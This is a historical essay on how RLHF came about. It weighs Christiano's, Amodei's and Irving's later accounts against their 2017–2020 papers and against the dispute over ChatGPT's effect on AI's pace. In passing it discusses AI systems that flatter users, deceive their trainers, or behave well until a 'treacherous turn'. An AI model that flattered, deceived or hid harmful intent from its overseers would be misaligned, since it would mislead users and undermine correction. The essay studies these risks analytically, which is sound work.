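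The authors attributed manipulation and dependence to malicious actors, but an ordinary company could cause both without intending to. If users favor an assistant that flatters them, and the company trains on their choices, the assistant will learn to flatter. The paper's example of clickbait is similar, since YouTube's recommendations could promote misleading headlines even if nobody at YouTube wanted them.

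The authors also expected job losses. A method that lets computers do work only people could do before makes employers more likely to automate that work, and the authors thought large-scale unemployment could do serious harm without suitable policies. Neither the paper nor the post includes an estimate of how many jobs would be lost or how soon. The software engineering and email tasks in the 2018 paper are examples of paid work that would be at risk.

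The researchers had used their own judgment to decide what counted as a good summary. They said this would probably be inappropriate for more complex goals on which people disagree, and that members of the groups a system affects should help define good behavior and work as labelers. The 2018 paper had left the question of who defines good behavior out of scope.

"Learning to summarize from human feedback" recommended studying the potential harms of its summarization models thoroughly before using them in "user-facing applications". The Reddit posts they summarized often contained offensive material or harmful social biases, so the models could produce summaries with the same faults. The authors evidently thought someone might offer such models to the public.

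### A chat assistant for the public

| Date | Source | Uses named | Kind of mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Christiano and colleagues | Cleaning a table, scrambling an egg | Illustration |
| June 2017 | The Register, reporting Amodei | Driving, organizing events, writing, tech support | Proposed application |
| November 2018 | Leike and colleagues | Ordering food, answering email, software engineering, running a business | Proposed application |
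| November 2018 | Leike and colleagues | Writing novels and research papers, personal assistance, cooking | Illustration |
| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Dialogue | Proposed application |
| June 2020 | OpenAI | Improving a language model on a customer's task | Product |
| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Dialogue, translation, question answering, speech synthesis, music, recommendations | Proposed application |
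| September 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | Driving | Illustration |

None of these sources predicts a general-purpose chat assistant that a company trains with human feedback and sells to the public, though each element appears in at least one of them. The 2018 paper mentioned a personal assistant, but considered only a single system learning from its own user. Both language papers named dialogue. The API was general-purpose, but its customers were developers, and human feedback was an option for adapting the model to one task at a time. OpenAI later used the method on GPT-3 to make InstructGPT, which follows instructions on many kinds of task, and then for ChatGPT in 2022.

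OpenAI's rules for its API suggest that in 2020 it would have regarded a chatbot that answers anyone's questions about anything as risky. By September, its staff had to review each customer's application before launch, and one key question was how open-ended it was. Such a chatbot is about as open-ended as an application can be. OpenAI considered applications that let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt "especially susceptible to misuse", and suggested precautions such as limiting topics, length and who had access. These rules applied to customers, though, and OpenAI could have had different plans for itself.

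The lack of a prediction is only weak evidence of what the researchers privately expected, because scientific papers seldom announce products and OpenAI had nothing to sell until the summer of 2020. OpenAI mentioned human feedback on the day it started selling.

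## How the authors later explained their reasons

In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Paul Christiano published his fullest account of why he had worked on RLHF, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023). By then some people worried about AI safety were arguing that the method had done more harm than good, because it made AI more profitable and so sped up its development. Christiano answered them by setting out his justification for his work from 2017 to 2020, which he said he still stood by. He had left OpenAI two years earlier, so he was defending several years of his own work rather than his employer.

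### Christiano's reasons

Christiano started from views he dated to 2015. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, judge its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, and then train it to take actions they rated highly. He contrasted this with trying to write human values down as a formula or define a safe property such as low impact on the world.

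He expected simple versions of this approach to run into difficulties and possibly fail altogether, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well until it has a chance to cause harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. Safety researchers call this second problem a treacherous turn. He didn't know whether these problems would become fatal before AI had transformed society. Many of the proposed remedies still relied on expensive human judgments.

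Christiano had long been interested in those remedies, including amplification and adversarial training, in which developers look for situations that make a system misbehave and train it on them. But before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical for "more boring reasons", so they had little interest in its deeper problems. Also, nobody could build the remedies until the basic method worked. He wrote that he had worked on RLHF "to try to facilitate and motivate work on fixes".

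The post lists several benefits of a working version. Debate and recursive reward modeling could build directly on it. Researchers could observe its failures instead of only arguing about them, and people would find a proposed fix more convincing once they had seen the problem. Researchers could also learn which older alignment research still mattered, since much of it was needed only if learning from people required far too many human judgments. They would also get practice turning theory into working systems. Christiano thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, dismissed plans as too complicated even though some were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters.

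Christiano didn't say which of these benefits he had in mind in 2017 and which he noticed afterwards. The link to more advanced methods appears in the 2018 papers, but the list as a whole is better evidence of how he judged the work in 2023.

He also discussed the objection that RLHF covers up problems by training systems not to do things that look bad. He replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that RLHF makes it easier to produce realistic examples of systems misleading their judges. He accepted that most of the benefits would disappear if the whole approach couldn't work, as some critics believed. But he thought the existing arguments could support a 50% probability, not 90%, that AI systems would learn to deceive their trainers.

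In the post, Christiano warned readers to reject any "vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'". He wanted each project to come with an argument that it addresses an important failure. One example he gave was getting more correct answers on questions where people can't easily judge the answer and no other feedback exists. By that standard, a summarizer that people like better is not in itself progress on alignment. Amodei in 2017 and the reward modeling paper in 2018 had already expressed similar reservations.

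### His account and the record

Christiano also described how the project developed, and much of that can be compared with what the teams published at the time.

| What Christiano recalled in 2023 | Documents of 2017 to 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2017, most researchers thought learning from human judgments was impractical | The 2017 paper stresses how far it cut the cost, but doesn't report colleagues' opinions | Partly supported |
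| He considered using only a program's answers, and Amodei persuaded him to go straight to human feedback | The 2017 paper used both, without explaining the decision | Silent |
| He planned a version for language models by mid-2018 and a first version of amplification around the end of that year | Ziegler confirmed in 2018 that a team was working on language, but gave no such dates | Partly supported |
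| Irving joined in mid-2017 and wanted to start with RLHF, then go beyond it using debate | The 2018 debate paper uses a reward model to judge most debates | Supported |
| The 2020 summarization work made the method seem ready for use in products | OpenAI had already offered human feedback to customers, but the 2020 paper advised studying possible harms before any public use | Mixed |

The dates he gave are plausible. He said both plans took about 2.5 times as long as he had expected. Counting from mid-2017, the one-year language plan would have finished around the end of 2019, and OpenAI published its GPT-2 results that September. The 18-month amplification plan would have finished in early 2021, and the book summaries came out later that year.

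He also recalled that Alec Radford helped him build a prototype in mid-2017 with LSTMs, an older kind of language model, but that it didn't look promising enough to scale up. If he is right, the team was already trying the method on language around the time it published the backflip experiment. Amodei may therefore have been speculating less than it seemed when he suggested to The Register that summer that the method might help with writing and tech support.

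His most important claim is that he saw RLHF from the start as groundwork for better methods. The 2017 paper doesn't mention this, but he published the amplification paper 16 months later, long before anyone had reason to defend RLHF against the charge of speeding up AI. In March 2019, the Future of Life Institute's introduction to a podcast interview with Irving described debate as a method of reward learning that OpenAI was exploring, and as part of OpenAI's work on training systems for increasingly complex questions. The connection between reward learning and debate was therefore public six months before the GPT-2 paper. This makes his account of his own motives credible, though it doesn't show that his 2017 co-authors all shared them.

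### The argument over ChatGPT

Christiano had also written that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now", because imitation worked nearly as well. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that it had removed a barrier to selling language models. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment, and attributed most of that effect to RLHF.

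Habryka also doubted that others would have developed the method soon. He said that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own version except Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded or joined. (The gap was actually almost two and a half years, which helps his argument.)

Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI designed it for conversation with the public and made it easy to use, when most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought supervised training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. He believed John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and thought Schulman, an RL specialist, would have used RLHF or something equally good even without the earlier work.

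The earlier documents support part of this reply. By 2019 other groups were also training summarizers and dialogue systems on human feedback, so the method was unlikely to depend on one team, though that doesn't show how soon someone else would have made it work at scale. The 2020 paper leaves open whether supervised training would have done as well, because its team never compared RLHF with training on demonstrations by trained labelers. But OpenAI argued in 2020 that human feedback was more cost-effective than larger models for a particular task, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the method had little commercial importance.

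As evidence, Christiano cited two versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, and he considered the difference between them modest. Another commenter pointed out that the supervised version had learned to imitate the outputs human reviewers rated highest. Both models therefore learned from human judgments, so the comparison is better evidence of the value of RL than of the value of learning from people's preferences.

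Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which one observer guessed had not been through RLHF. Habryka called it "economically unviable" because it behaved so badly. But someone else replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it poorly, since the chatbot repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not.

The two came closer on the $10 billion. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which would make $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano had called the claim "totally unreasonable", but said he could probably accept it on such a broad definition of investment. He had also objected that if ChatGPT mattered that much, the effects of all the other important products and decisions would add up to more than the actual variation in investment. He partly withdrew that objection too. Independent effects partly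 cancel out, so a hundred factors that each move investment up or down by $10 billion produce a typical total change, in billions of dollars, of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

and not 1,000.

They still disagreed about the consequences. Christiano estimated that if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, advanced AI would have arrived one to four weeks later, while Habryka's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. In a footnote added much later, Christiano guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These are all guesses, and Christiano had an obvious interest in a low number.

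The exchange is more useful as evidence of what Christiano expected at the time. Habryka recalled that in earlier conversations Christiano had thought RLHF unlikely to have such a large commercial effect, because people focused on capabilities would otherwise already have been working on it. Habryka warned that he might be misremembering, but Christiano similarly wrote that his team was doing the work "before it was a big deal commercially". The two accounts broadly agree that Christiano did not foresee a boom, and Habryka, as a critic, had no reason to make that up in his favor.

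Later that year, Christiano said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he had expected RLHF to happen at some point anyway, so his contribution was "mostly a case of acceleration". He guessed that the publicity around ChatGPT had done slightly more harm than good. But he thought alignment work reduced the risk of AI takeover enough to justify the extra speed.

### The models were too small

If someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's team can take credit only for the good that came from having it sooner, just as it is responsible only for the harm that came from having it sooner. Christiano valued the head start because it let researchers begin later work sooner.

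However, he conceded in the comments that most of the follow-up work had not gone well with GPT-3 and seemed to start working only later. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on approaches better suited to small models. He called this the most compelling argument against the work having had much impact. His "big miscalculation" was expecting debate and decomposition (splitting up tasks, as in amplification) to start producing interesting results with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller GPT-3 models. He was off by a factor of about 100.

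OpenAI didn't publish Curie's size, but outsiders commonly estimate it at about 6.7 billion parameters, the same as the larger summarizer of 2020. If Christiano was measuring size in parameters, he had expected interesting results from models the size his team was already training, but those results required hundreds of billions of parameters.

No paper from the period states such a threshold. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues thought language models were probably not ready, but they didn't say how far off they were. Christiano's admission is among the more believable parts of his account because it weakens his case.

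### Did OpenAI scale up language models for RLHF?

Dario Amodei went further in the recorded conversation among Anthropic's co-founders, describing RLHF as "the whole reason for scaling these models up", because earlier models weren't smart enough for it. He said the company still believed in this connection between safety and scaling.

There is good evidence that this was one of the reasons. In 2019, Amodei told a journalist that his team wanted a language model that people could give feedback on and that was strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values. Christiano's account of the failed prototype also fits, since the team ran into the limits of weak language models in 2017.

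"The whole reason" is still an exaggeration. In the same conversation, another co-founder said that the safety team had also worked on scaling to forecast AI progress, so that people would take it and its risks seriously. Amodei told Fortune (2023) that after GPT-2 and GPT-3, a group within OpenAI had believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep getting better with more computing power, and that scaling alone would not be enough. He didn't present the first as a means to the second. The GPT-3 paper, which he co-wrote in 2020, mentions learning from humans only as a promising research direction.

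Amodei stood to benefit from the stronger version, because Anthropic builds some of the most capable AI models and says it does so for safety. If safety research needed larger models from the beginning, the company's strategy looks like a continuation of that research.

His claim also makes Christiano's defense harder to sustain. Christiano told his critics that the better argument for harm was that people motivated by safety had helped to train language models, "not the RLHF stuff". But if they scaled up those models partly to use RLHF, the plan for human feedback is partly responsible for GPT-2 and GPT-3.

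### Irving's account

Geoffrey Irving led the first language project and later moved to DeepMind. He described how he came to safety research in Cognitive Revolution's *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*, a podcast from March 2026. While at Google Brain he had known about AI safety but hadn't seen a good way to work on it. When he joined OpenAI, he said, Amodei and Christiano already had ideas about safety and how machine learning would develop, and he followed their lead. (The automatic transcript puts this in 2015, which is probably an error, because he also gives that as the year he joined Google Brain. Christiano's date of mid-2017 fits better.)

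Irving said his contribution drew on theoretical computer science, which studies how to check a computation done by someone with more computing power than you have. The debate paper's use of complexity theory supports this. Christiano said Irving was more convinced than he was that language was the most important area to study. Each credited the other with part of the plan, so neither seems to be inflating his own role.

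Irving's later work also fits this account. AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022) presented three of his projects as steps towards debate. In these projects, he and his colleagues had language models find their own flaws, support their claims with citations, and estimate how uncertain they should be about an answer.

In June 2026, Irving told 80,000 Hours about a disagreement with Amodei that doesn't appear in the joint papers. He said they had sketched their positions on blackboards at OpenAI in 2018 or 2019. As Irving remembers it, Amodei thought a model trained on plenty of good behavior would keep behaving well as it was scaled up. Irving expected a sharp change once systems became more capable than people, because none of the training data would come from that situation, and he didn't trust good behavior to carry over.

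Amodei and Irving co-wrote both the debate paper and the GPT-2 paper, so they may have supported the same experiments for somewhat different reasons. Amodei thought human feedback on a larger model might itself be much of the solution, while Irving thought people needed something like debate before their judgments became unreliable.

This is only one side's recollection, and the record partly conflicts with it. In October 2018, Amodei co-wrote the amplification paper, which warned that a system trained on user satisfaction might deceive its users, so he evidently didn't think training on people's approval would always produce good behavior. Irving also has a stake in drawing this contrast. He co-founded Resolution, an organization that studies how to align AI more capable than people, and its work is most valuable if the large AI companies are too confident that good behavior will carry over.

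### How to read the silences

The 2017 paper does not mention debate, amplification or larger language models. This omission would be stronger evidence against the later accounts if the authors had felt free to discuss such plans in a conference paper.

The Anthropic co-founders suggested that researchers in this period did not feel free to speak openly. Amodei recalled that in 2014 there were things an AI researcher couldn't say. He said that he and a colleague wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016 to connect the abstract subject of AI safety to the machine learning of the time. Another co-founder called the paper almost "a kind of political project". He had spoken to about 20 researchers at Google Brain to build support for publishing it. The aim was to list problems that credible people at different institutions would accept as reasonable. Looking back, he thought the list hadn't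 held up very well, but that the paper had helped establish that the subject was worth taking seriously.

Amodei's remarks from July 2017 support Christiano's account, since Amodei already thought that safety research should also be worth doing as ordinary machine learning. A team with that approach might well have left its more speculative reasons out of a paper about Atari games and simulated robots, so the omission is only weak evidence against the account. It still isn't evidence for the account, and readers can't assume that everything missing from the 2017 paper matches what its authors said later.

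All these recollections come from people who were at OpenAI at the time. They don't show what Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg hoped to achieve at DeepMind.
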